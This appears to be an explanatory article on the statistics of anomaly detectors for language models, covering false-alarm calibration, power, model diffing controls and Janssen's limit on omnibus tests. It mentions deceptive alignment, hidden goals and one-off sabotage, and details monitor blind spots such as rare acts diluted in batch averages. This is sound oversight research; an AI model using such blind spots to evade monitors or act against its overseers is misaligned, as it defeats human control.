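# Statistical power and false alarms of detectors with no specified alternative hypothesis

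## What does a detector test when nobody has said what the danger looks like?

Engineers build a hypothesis-free detector from examples of normal behaviour alone, without having to describe the danger beforehand. The detector gives each new observation an anomaly score, which measures how far the observation departs from those examples, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In AI safety, researchers have proposed such detectors for finding hidden goals or faulty reasoning in language models, where the people responsible for a model may not know what to look for. Examples of normal behaviour are enough to estimate how often the detector will raise a false alarm, but not how often it will catch a real danger.

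### A detector built from trusted prompts

One of the simplest detectors of this kind appears in work by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations. Johnston and colleagues ran a model on trusted prompts, on which they took its behaviour to be normal, and recorded the activations. For each layer they computed the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how closely each pair of numbers varies together. The anomaly score of a new prompt with activations x is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean:

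D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

This score measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose the activations were only two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 on the trusted prompts. A prompt 5 above the mean on the first number would score 5, but one 5 above the mean on the second would score only 0.5, because the second number often varies that much. The covariance also matters. If the two numbers nearly always rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.99), a prompt with one number a standard deviation above its mean and the other a standard deviation below would score about 14, although neither value is unusual by itself.

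Johnston and colleagues trained the models in this experiment to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names ("Alice" and similar) and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another ("Bob" and similar). The trusted prompts were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test prompts were hard questions with new names of both kinds. In the stricter version of the task, the detector's builders used no Bob-like prompts. In a looser version, they could also use the test prompts, but without labels showing which kind of name each one contained. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner lists the missing labels as one of the central difficulties, because labels would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning.

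### Why leave the danger undescribed?

When labels exist, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that detects one named concept from a model's activations. For comparison, Johnston and colleagues trained one to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, then used its score to pick out the Bob-like answers.

A targeted search uses one or more probes, each for a concept named in advance, so it can miss a hidden goal that nobody thought to name. Even backdoor detection (the search for secret triggers that switch a model to malicious behaviour) typically relies on a guess about the trigger, such as a rare code word. Anomaly detection involves no such guess, which Johnston and colleagues identify as the key difference between the two.

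The proposal to apply this idea to the inner workings of AI models goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posted in November 2022 and which describes joint work with Mark Xu. His example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The owner wants to know whether the model predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond will stay, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras, leave a fake, or do something else that nobody has foreseen. Christiano suggests collecting cases in which the diamond really does stay, learning how the model arrives at its predictions in those cases, and flagging any new case in which it reaches the same prediction in a different way. He looks for anomalies in how the model processes an input, because an odd-looking input may be processed normally and an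 innocuous one may not.

Christiano also hoped to apply this approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, then acts against its overseers once it can. If acting against them involves reasoning that played no part in training, a detector might flag it in time to shut the model down and retrain it. He conceded that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because nobody can supervise the model adequately on the flagged cases.

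His version requires a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, which ARC did not yet have. Jenner notes that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition either. The Mahalanobis detector does not need such a definition. It relies on the hypothesis, which Johnston and colleagues state, that anomalous cases produce statistical outliers in the network's activity.

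### Fisher's test, and Neyman and Pearson's

The detector tests a null hypothesis, the claim that observations come from the reference distribution of normal behaviour. An alternative hypothesis describes the distribution of observations when the danger is present. The false-alarm rate α is the probability of an alarm when nothing dangerous is present. The power π is the probability of an alarm when a given danger is present, and the miss rate is 1 − π.

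R. A. Fisher, the statistician who did most to spread significance tests from 1925 on, tested a null hypothesis without specifying an alternative. *Testing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, and Bayes* (Christensen, 2005) compares the logic to a proof by contradiction in which the contradiction is never absolute. The test ranks possible outcomes by their probability under the distribution of ordinary data and rejects the null hypothesis if the observed outcome is among the least probable. The Mahalanobis detector is exactly this type of test when the trusted activations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, because the points with the largest Mahalanobis distance then have the lowest probability density.

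Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, considered whether a group of stars that appear close together in the sky form a system or are grouped by chance. They argued that however improbable the grouping is under chance, that improbability alone is not evidence of another cause. With a continuous measurement such as an angle, every exact value has probability zero, so every observation is improbable in this sense. They proposed instead to look for a rule of behaviour that is not wrong too often in the long run. Keeping the false alarm rate α low is easy, since one can shrink the set of outcomes that trigger an alarm, but choosing among sets with the same α requires an alternative hypothesis.

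If the alternative is fully specified, the most powerful test for a given α raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is above a cutoff. This ratio is the probability of outcome x under the alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. To see why this test is the most powerful, compare its alarm region with any other region of equal α. The parts that the two regions don't share have the same probability under the null hypothesis. Outcomes only in the first region have ratios above the cutoff, while outcomes only in the other have ratios below it, so replacing the first set with the second cannot increase power.

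A small example from Christensen makes the gap between the two approaches plain. There are four possible outcomes. Read his null distribution as normal behaviour and one of his alternatives as the danger:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under normal behaviour | 0.980 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Probability under the danger | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90 |

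At α = 1%, Fisher's kind of test raises an alarm on outcomes 2 and 3, the rarest under normal behaviour, and its power against this danger is 0.002. The Neyman–Pearson test raises an alarm on outcome 4 and has a power of 0.9. Both tests have the same false-alarm rate, so that rate is a poor guide to the chance of catching a particular danger. Christensen does not count the difference in power against Fisher's approach, which was never meant to decide between two hypotheses. At α = 2% the two tests coincide.

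Fisher knew that some tests are more sensitive than others, but he objected that nobody could properly quantify the difference. Lehmann, in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (1993), quotes him as calling the second kind of error "incalculable" from the null hypothesis alone, because its frequency depends on how closely the rival hypotheses resemble the null. Senn, in *Fisher's alternative to the alternative* (2012), reconstructs Fisher's reasoning from a 1938 letter. Choosing the most powerful test requires first choosing an alternative, and anyone who could do that with confidence would already know more than the experiment was designed to find out. Fisher concluded that one should use tests that have proved sensitive in past experience. Senn sympathizes but thinks this is not entirely fair, because no statistician has that much experience and in practice people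 combine experience with argument.

Physicists face the same problem when they look for departures from established theory. In *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, written for particle physicists, Cousins (2018) explains that if the alternative is not specified, only α, the false-alarm rate, can be calculated. The power is unknown, and there is no definite answer to which test is best. One can still look for a good omnibus test, meaning a test intended to react to any departure from the null hypothesis, but Cousins warns that popular ones may have poor power against the alternatives that matter.

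Even when nobody has specified the danger, the choice of what to measure tends to reflect a guess about it. Fisher advised experimenters to choose tests sensitive to the faults they thought likely. Anyone building a detector on a language model has to choose a layer, a set of features and a scoring rule, and each choice makes some departures from normal easier to detect than others.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also doesn't show what is wrong. Christensen points out that when a standard test of whether an average is zero rejects, the average may differ from zero, or the data may be dependent, not normally distributed, or unequally variable. A detector on an AI model may also reject because of benign novelty, which is harmless behaviour or change that the reference data did not contain. An alarm on benign novelty correctly rejects the null hypothesis, but it is still a false alarm for the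 person who has to investigate it.

### How much an alarm changes the odds

What an overseer wants in the end is the probability that the danger is present, given that the detector did or did not raise an alarm. Bayes' theorem supplies it. The probability of danger given an alarm equals π times the prior probability of danger, divided by the overall probability of an alarm. The probability of no danger given an alarm equals α times the prior probability of no danger, divided by the same quantity. Dividing the first equation by the second removes the common term and leaves

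odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × π/α

The factor π/α is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, and the same steps give (1 − π)/(1 − α) as the likelihood ratio of no alarm. Both ratios are for the detector's output, whereas the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) in the Neyman–Pearson test is for a single outcome x.

If the prior odds of danger are 1 to 99, and a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 50%, then 100 of every 10,000 cases are dangerous. The detector flags 50 of these and 99 of the 9,900 harmless cases, so a flagged case has a 50 in 149 chance of being dangerous, or about 34%. The other 50 dangerous cases are among the 9,851 it doesn't flag, so an unflagged case has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 50, to 50 to 99, and the absence of an alarm roughly halves them, to about 1 to 196.

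The 50% power in this calculation has to be assumed for a hypothesis-free detector, because normal data can supply only α. If the power were 1%, the same as α, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be 1, and the alarm would carry no information about that danger. In Christensen's example the ratio for Fisher's test is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, so an alarm cuts the odds of that particular danger to a fifth of what they were. An alarm has no fixed evidential weight because power can differ this much from one kind of anomaly to another.

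### One response, a batch, or a whole model

The calculation also depends on what counts as a case. If each response is a case, the null hypothesis is that the model produced the response in the normal way, and a false alarm is a harmless response that somebody has to read. An α of 1% then means that the detector flags one in a hundred harmless responses for as long as the model is in use.

When a detector tests a batch of responses, the null hypothesis is that the whole batch comes from the reference distribution. Testing a batch can reveal a shift too small to detect in any single response. If a hidden behavior shifts some activation by a fifth of a standard deviation, a single response looks ordinary, but the average over 400 independent responses lies four standard errors from the reference mean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports better detection from methods that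 evaluate whole batches than from methods that evaluate one point at a time. However, an alarm on a batch average does not identify the responses responsible, and a false alarm means investigating a harmless batch.

The third possible unit is the model itself, regardless of what it is doing at the moment. ARC expects recognising a backdoor attack with the triggering input in hand to be radically easier than finding out whether a model "at rest" contains a backdoor. Model diffing also tests whole models. It compares two versions of a model, usually from before and after training, to find what changed. Since all training changes something, using model diffing as an alarm requires a reference for how much harmless training changes a model.

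At this level, a false alarm is a harmless model or training run that the detector flags, and α is the proportion of harmless models or runs flagged. The prior odds also apply to the model rather than to a single response, and believing that the odds are 1 to 99 that a model is dangerous is very different from believing the same of one response. Reference data are also far scarcer, because a developer may have thousands of trusted prompts but only twenty harmless training runs, which are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% directly.

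## How is the threshold set from normal data, and when is the promised false-alarm rate wrong?

To set a threshold, the detector's builders need held-out normal cases, meaning ones they did not use to fit the detector. They score these cases and place the threshold above all but a small share of the scores.

Suppose the builders of a Mahalanobis detector estimate the mean and covariance of 500 activations from 1,000 trusted prompts. The squared distances of those same prompts will average about 500. If the activations follow a normal distribution, new prompts of the same kind will average about 1,000, because the estimated covariance matrix fits chance variation in the original prompts as well as the real pattern. A threshold just above the original distances would raise an alarm on nearly every new prompt.

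### Ranking a new score among normal ones

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a procedure that works with any anomaly score. The builders split the reference data in two, fit the detector on one part, and use it to score the n cases in the other part, the calibration set. For each new case they count the calibration scores that are at least as high, and compute the conformal p-value:

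p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α. With 1,000 calibration scores and an α of 1%, this happens when at most nine of those scores equal or exceed the new one, so the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the n calibration cases, and no scores are tied, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands among the top k is therefore k/(n + 1). This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector, so even a detector that assigned random scores would have the correct false-alarm rate.

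The smallest p-value the formula can produce is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than every normal one. An α of 0.01% therefore requires at least 9,999 normal cases. With fewer, no case could trigger an alarm, however strange it was. The builders could instead fit a curve to the scores and extrapolate beyond the highest, but the false-alarm rate would then depend on the curve's shape where they have no data. Bates and colleagues accept that methods based on a full probability model may be more powerful, particularly when anomalies are strong but rare. They prefer the conformal method when clean data are available but an accurate model is not.

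### How far the true rate can stray

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the builders might have drawn. They have only one, and if its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as they use that set.

The exact distribution of this error is known. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so the scores can be treated as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. When the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For the tenth highest of 1,000 scores, its mean is about 1% and its standard deviation about 0.3 percentage points. The table gives the spread for three sizes of calibration set, all with an intended α of 1%.

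| Normal cases in the calibration set | Threshold | Average true rate | Range covering the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.99% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1.00% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 1.00% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The standard deviation of the actual false-alarm rate, as a fraction of the intended rate α, is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold. For an α of 0.01%, the minimum of 9,999 normal cases leaves only one such score, so the standard deviation is as large as the intended rate. Reducing it to a tenth of that rate would take about a million normal cases.

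Suppose the threshold is already fixed and the builders check it on n further normal cases without seeing a false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound on the rate is called the rule of three. With no false alarms in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and supporting a claim of 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases with no false alarms.

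Builders who want more than an average guarantee can raise the threshold. With 1,000 calibration scores, using the fifth highest instead of the tenth gives about 97% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction that covers every value of α at once, so builders can choose the threshold after seeing the scores. For the guarantee to hold for 90% of calibration sets of this size, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. In tests with a target of at most 20% false alarms among all alarms, it lowered average power from 68% to 61% on credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% on a benchmark of digits.

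These figures assume independent cases. A thousand responses from fifty conversations contain less information than a thousand from separate conversations, so the true rate can vary more than the table shows. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the Beta distribution as a benchmark and measures the departure from it when data break the assumption.

Testing whole batches makes an unlucky calibration set more harmful. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values in a batch and compares the total with what independent p-values would produce. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, because low calibration scores make all of them too small. The correlation between any two is tiny, but its effect adds up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test cases as calibration cases, a combined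 test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a real rate of about 20%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. Bates and colleagues give a correction. A simpler remedy is to treat each batch as a single case and rank its score among those of normal batches, but this uses up data quickly, since an α of 1% with batches of 400 responses requires 99 normal batches, or 39,600 responses.

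### The look-everywhere effect

Some detectors learn from the same data they test. For example, an overseer might train a classifier to distinguish a model's recent activations from trusted ones, then inspect the activations it flags. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (Hein, Nachman and Shih, 2025) studies how this affects false alarms in particle physics. The detectors in the study compare recorded events with a background sample that contains only known physics, find where the recorded events are most over-represented, and calculate whether the excess there is too large to be chance.

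In their simplest experiment, they drew 25,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and planted no anomaly. They divided the area between −2 and 2 on each axis into 25 bins, chose the bin with the largest excess, and computed its p-value as if they had picked that bin in advance. The resulting p-values were far too small. If 25 p-values are independent, the smallest falls below 0.01 in about 22% of data sets with no anomaly.

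Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) distinguishes the local p-value, which applies to one place chosen beforehand, from the global p-value, the probability of an excess at least as significant anywhere in the search. With a list of 25 bins, the correction is fairly straightforward. A neural network has no such list because every setting of its weights picks out a different region, so Hein and colleagues call the problem a look-everywhere effect. They link it to overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training data.

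They compared three ways of using the data:

- **The same data for training and testing.** The p-values were badly miscalibrated for the bins, for neural networks and for boosted decision trees (classifiers that combine many small trees of yes-or-no splits).
- **Separate data for training and testing.** The p-values were correct for all three.
- **Five-fold cross-validation.** The researchers divided the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. The p-values were still somewhat too small for the bins, because a large chance excess tends to survive in several parts, so that different rounds select the same bin. The error grew when they increased the number of parts from two to five and then to ten, which makes the training sets overlap more.

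In the five-fold version of this experiment, early stopping on validation data removed the error for the neural network but did little to reduce it for the decision trees.

Hein and colleagues then used the LHC Olympics, a public benchmark of simulated particle collisions, with 120,000 events each in the background sample and the data under test. Each event had four features instead of two. Where miscalibration had appeared before, it was now worse, probably because samples with more features can differ by chance in more ways. Training and testing on the same data sometimes produced p-values of exactly zero, which the researchers had no way to correct.

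Hein and colleagues also planted simulated decays of a hypothetical heavy particle to test how well each arrangement found them. Classifiers trained on all the data separated the planted events best, those trained on half did worst, and five-fold cross-validation came in between. Stopping the networks early also hurt detection, because they sometimes began to pick up the signal only around the fortieth pass through the data, long after the early stop. They conclude that it may be worth accepting the small miscalibration of cross-validation and correcting for it, though an independent test set is always the safe choice. Their experiments assume that the background distribution is known. They expect the results to carry over to other kinds of anomaly detection but have not tested this.

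Amram and colleagues describe another way to calibrate a comparison between two data sets, the permutation test. The analyst pools the reference and observed cases, reassigns their labels at random, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this many times to see what values chance alone produces. If the detector learns from the data, the analyst has to retrain it after every shuffle. Otherwise, the shuffled results leave out the search that produced the original result.

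A researcher can also raise the false-alarm rate by checking several scores, each against its own threshold. Suppose they compute anomaly scores at 32 layers of a language model and raise an alarm whenever any layer passes its own 1% threshold. If the layers were independent, about 28% of normal cases would trigger an alarm. The actual rate would be lower because neighbouring layers are correlated, but the researcher would have to measure how much lower. To correct for this, they can put the layers' scores on a common scale, take the most extreme one as each case's overall score, and rank it among the overall scores of held-out normal cases.

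### Normal, or merely harmless?

All these precautions control the false-alarm rate under the null hypothesis that a new case comes from the reference distribution. The person reading the alarms wants to know whether the case is harmless, and harmless cases can also come from outside that distribution (benign novelty). In physics, a faulty instrument can produce a real departure from the background that has nothing to do with new particles, and Amram and colleagues advise designing searches to be less sensitive to such departures. A language model in use will receive inputs with new topics, languages and file formats. In the experiment by Johnston and colleagues, even the harmless test prompts were harder than the trusted ones and used new names.

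Let α be the rate that calibration promises for cases from the reference distribution. Let b be the share of harmless traffic that is benign but new, and f the fraction of this new traffic that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate over all harmless traffic is then

(1 − b)α + b·f

If α is 0.1%, 2% of harmless traffic is new, and the detector flags 30% of that new traffic, the false-alarm rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 0.7%. This is seven times the rate the threshold was calibrated to give. Out of 100,000 harmless responses, the detector flags 698, of which 98 are familiar and 600 are new.

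A larger calibration set would not help, because the excess false alarms come from cases that the reference distribution does not include. With the same f, the false-alarm rate would be roughly double the promised rate even if new traffic made up only 0.33% of the total. The excess also makes an alarm weaker evidence. If the detector has 50% power against some danger, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 500 at the promised rate but only about 72 at the actual rate.

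Batch tests are even more prone to false alarms when normal data changes, because averaging makes a small shift detectable whether it comes from a hidden behaviour or from a school holiday that changes what users ask about.

Neither f nor power can be calculated from the reference data. The overall false-alarm rate can still be measured by having people check that a random sample of recent traffic is harmless, then counting the alarms. By the rule of three, 3,000 checked responses without an alarm would support a rate of at most 0.1%. This relies on reviewers recognising harm, which is doubtful for a hidden goal that nobody has thought of, and the result holds only until the traffic changes again.

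Recalibrating on recent traffic without reviewing it first lowers the number of alarms on benign novelty, but it can also make the detector miss dangerous cases. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 recent cases come from a dangerous behaviour and have the 20 highest scores. For an α of 0.1%, the threshold will be the tenth-highest score, which belongs to one of the dangerous cases, and the detector will miss about half of such cases from then on.

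### Null controls for model diffing

When the detector tests a whole model, the same ranking procedure needs harmless training runs instead of harmless prompts. A developer trains several models in ways believed to be harmless (the null controls), scores each by how far it differs from its starting point, and ranks the suspect model's score among theirs. An α of 1% requires at least 99 controls. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

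Published tests often have fewer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that rates fine-tuned models for risk, with a test set of eight adversarial models and five benign ones. Ranked against five benign models, no suspect can have a conformal p-value below 1/6. Even if an auditor raised no false alarm on any of the five, the exact 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 45%. (The approximation 3/n is too crude for so few cases.)

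Repeating both the suspect and the harmless training allows smaller p-values. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a text generator, with three runs of each. It notes that an exact two-sided rank test on three runs against three cannot give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run of one kind beats every run of the other. With five runs of each, the minimum would be about 0.008.

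What controls account for matters more than how many there are, and recent work uses several kinds. The weakest compares a model with itself. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) present a diffing method that learns a common dictionary of features for two models. It scores each feature between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that both models share it equally. To check that the method did not report false differences, they applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta. The features reserved for differences all scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out one kind of spurious finding, but a threshold set from identical copies could flag any trained model, harmless or not.

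A stricter control repeats the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) does this for benchmark scores. Its reruns keep the data, settings and number of steps the same, while the seed changes the order of the data and some initial weights. The study uses the resulting spread of scores as the null distribution, and compares every effect of a change in training against it. This spread was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually report, which leaves out variation between runs.

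Rerunning one training recipe with different seeds shows how much a model varies by chance. It can't show that the recipe is harmless, because if the training data instil a hidden goal, both runs will probably acquire it and look similar. A threshold set from these reruns is also too low for a new recipe. One of the five benign models in the auditing test was trained on Kashmiri text, and such a model will differ from its starting point by far more than two runs of an ordinary recipe differ from each other.

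Harmless fine-tunes with different content address that problem. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows how much the choice of control can change a conclusion. Altaf trained small language models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, computer code, or Wikipedia text with the words scrambled, and examined the matrix of weight changes that each training produced. One of his measures, stable rank, is low when a few directions account for much of the change. He expressed it as a fraction of its maximum:

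| Weight changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Random noise (difference between two random initialisations) | 0.436 |
| Training on instructions | 0.097 |
| Training on computer code | 0.094 |
| Training on Wikipedia | 0.093 |
| Training on scrambled Wikipedia text | 0.042 |

Instruction training produces a stable rank 4.5 times lower than random noise does. The Wikipedia and code runs show that this is an effect of training in general, which the comparison with noise alone could not distinguish from an effect of training a model to be a helpful assistant. A second seed changed the instruction result by only 0.001, so the measure is consistent across the two seeds, but it does not reveal what the training taught.

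Altaf found the same when he trained a model on pairs of answers labelled by preference. Randomly swapping half the labels left nothing to learn from them, but barely changed the result (0.055 instead of 0.053). Altaf is a single independent researcher, and the models he trained had at most half a billion parameters, although the general pattern also held in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion. His work concerns the shape of weight changes, so other ways of comparing models may distinguish content better.

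The controls also need to match the suspect run in ways unrelated to content. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, which took more than twice as much code, stable rank rose by 0.020, several times the difference between instructions and Wikipedia. Comparing a long suspect run with short harmless ones could therefore raise an alarm because of training length alone. Numerical precision also matters. In an early round of Altaf's experiments, the storage format rounded away small changes to the weights, so 77–98% of the weights never changed and the measured update was an artefact.

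The closest match is a control that differs from the suspect model only in the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses such pairs to test an auditing method that briefly trains a small number of a model's parameters to bring out a particular behaviour. The suspect model in each pair is a model organism, which researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The method could tell the organisms from their controls. Two older techniques, writing the start of the model's answer for it and having it speak as someone other than the assistant, could not. The method also distinguished Qwen3-14B, an ordinary released model, from seven organisms made by other researchers, but that comparison alone cannot rule out that the method reacted to the additional training rather than to the hidden behaviour.

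Researchers can build such exact controls because they planted the behaviour themselves and know what to leave out. A developer looking for an unknown danger must instead use a range of harmless runs similar to the suspect run in length, method and amount of data. Any harmless feature of the suspect run that these controls lack could still cause an alarm.

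## Why is there no single figure for the power of such a detector?

A detector has one false-alarm rate at a given threshold, but its power varies from one danger to another, as Christensen's example showed. Taking the lowest power over all possible dangers would give a single figure, but that figure is zero because some danger might produce only observations that score below the threshold.

Averaging power over the possible dangers would also give a single figure, but calculating it requires specifying how each danger is distributed and how likely it is. Fisher's objection to choosing an alternative applies to these choices too.

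Builders can't expect one score to have high power against every danger worth worrying about, because every score suits some alternatives better than others and one test can cover only a limited number of them. Collecting more data, modelling normal behaviour perfectly or measuring more features does not remove this limit.

### Every score has an implicit alternative

Let p₀(x) be the distribution of normal behaviour, and let s(x) be any positive score with a finite average on normal data. If a danger has a distribution proportional to s(x)p₀(x), its likelihood ratio is proportional to s(x), so raising an alarm when s(x) is high is exactly the Neyman–Pearson test for that danger. The detector is therefore the most powerful one for this alternative, even though its builders never named an alternative.

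For the Mahalanobis detector and normally distributed activations, one such alternative is that the activations keep their usual mean but their spread grows by the same factor in every direction. If a hidden behaviour instead made the activations vary less than usual, they would lie closer to the mean, and the detector would raise fewer alarms on that behaviour than on harmless cases. *Testing the Specification of Econometric Models in Regression and Non-Regression Directions* makes the general point for statistical models in economics that power depends on the model under test, the implicit alternative behind the test, and the process that actually generated the data.

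In *Comparison of Different Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Aslan and Zech compared tests that check whether a sample fits a given distribution. They set α at 5% and drew samples of 100 values from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with some contamination. One kind of contamination shifted the mean, and two others changed the variance. No test was best for all of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was sensitive to a shift in the mean, while Kuiper's test was useful for changes in variance.

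For each value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of observations below it with the expected share, and takes the largest gap. If the data shift upwards, the gaps all have the same sign and the largest one is big. If the data spread out, there are too many observations below the low values and too few below the high ones, which produces two smaller gaps of opposite sign. Kuiper's test adds the sizes of these two gaps, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the larger one.

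Tests that combine many p-values differ in the same way. In the simulations of *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017), Fisher's combination test had slightly more power when many of the combined null hypotheses were false, but an omnibus test had nearly 20 percentage points more when only one was. An overseer who tests a batch of responses would therefore want one test for a behaviour that affects many responses slightly and another for a single bad response.

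Running several tests at once is a sensible precaution. In *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, Rolke (2026) found in a large number of simulations that any one method may do well for some combinations of null hypothesis and alternative and fail badly for others. For comparing two samples of continuous data in two dimensions, he recommends three tests, one of them devised by Aslan and Zech. He chose his recommended sets so that at least one test had good power in every case he tried, but all three tests could still miss departures unlike those cases.

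### Janssen's limit

Designing a better omnibus test does not remove this problem. Janssen proves in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (2000) that any test has power well above α in only a limited number of unrelated directions, for departures up to a given strength. In every other direction, the test raises an alarm about as often as on normal data.

A direction here is a pattern of departure. Suppose a detector reads M activations which are independent on normal data and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A danger raises one of them by K and leaves the others alone. The M possible dangers are then M orthogonal directions of signal strength K. If m is the detector's power in its worst direction, and m is at least α, Janssen's result gives

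M(m − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

In the proof, the alarm variable equals 1 when the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. On normal data it has mean α and variance α(1 − α). Each direction has a likelihood ratio, which on normal data has mean 1 and variance exp(K²) − 1. The power in a direction is the average, over normal data, of the alarm variable times that likelihood ratio. Power minus α is therefore the covariance between the two.

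Because the activations are independent, the M likelihood ratios are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any variable with a set of uncorrelated variables add up to at most 1, just as a regression cannot explain more than 100% of the variance in its outcome. Each squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, so the sum of (power − α)² over all M directions is at most α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1). Each term in that sum is at least (m − α)², which gives the inequality.

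With α = 1% and K = 3, the right-hand side is about 80.2. A test aimed at one known direction raises an alarm when that activation is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The danger moves the activation up by 3, so the test has a power of about 75%. A test that has to cover every direction can do no better than this:

| Number of possible directions (M) | Upper limit on power in the worst direction |
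|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 4% |

The same limits apply to the average power over the M directions. A test may have high power in a few directions, but with these values of α and K it can reach 50% power in at most 334. The proof does not depend on how the detector works, so the limit is the same for a neural network trained on unlimited normal data as for a simple formula.

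The inequality is uninformative for fewer than about 150 directions, because its limit is then above the 75% power that a perfectly aimed test achieves. The limit also rises very quickly as the signal grows. At K = 4, it allows a power of 95% even with 100,000 directions, about the same as for a test aimed at the right one. Actual tests can fall far below these upper limits. Still, the result rules out a detector with good power against every moderate departure in a space of many thousands of dimensions, and a layer of a language model typically has thousands of activations.

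Escanciano (2009), in *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests*, reached a similar conclusion about tests that economists use when they have no particular alternative in mind. These tests have substantial power against small departures only within a space of finitely many dimensions, and researchers usually do not know which space it is. Janssen advises statisticians to find out where the tests in their software are sensitive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median. It concentrates more on these shifts as α shrinks, so it behaves more like a general test at an α of 5% or 10% than at a very small α. Changing α can thus change which departures a test detects as well as how many.

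### More data helps only if the danger persists

Many omnibus tests are consistent, which means that their power against any fixed departure from the null hypothesis approaches 100% as the sample grows. Janssen gives this as one reason people trust them. Consistency doesn't contradict his theorem, because the two results hold different things fixed.

If a danger shifts every observation by δ standard deviations, n independent observations together give a signal strength of K = δ√n. A shift of 0.2 reaches K = 3 after 225 observations and K = 5 after 625, where the inequality no longer restricts a test even with 100,000 directions. With enough data, a consistent test will therefore detect any fixed departure. However, Janssen shows that the inequality holds in the same form at every sample size for departures that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The limits in the table apply to shifts of 0.2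 at 225 observations and to shifts of 0.02 at 22,500. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that a test will detect a danger with the sample an overseer actually has.

A larger sample may not help if the danger is a single act. Suppose a model sabotages one task but otherwise behaves normally, and the sabotage raises one activation by 3 standard deviations in one response. Testing that response alone, in the right direction, has a 75% chance of triggering an alarm at α = 1%. If the overseer instead tests the average over a batch of 400 responses, the sabotage shifts that average by only 0.0075 standard deviations, or 0.15 standard errors, and the chance of an alarm falls to about 1.5%. The overseer can wait for more observations of a persistent tendency, but a rare act may provide only one, which may come too late to prevent harm.

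### A perfect model of normal behaviour is not enough
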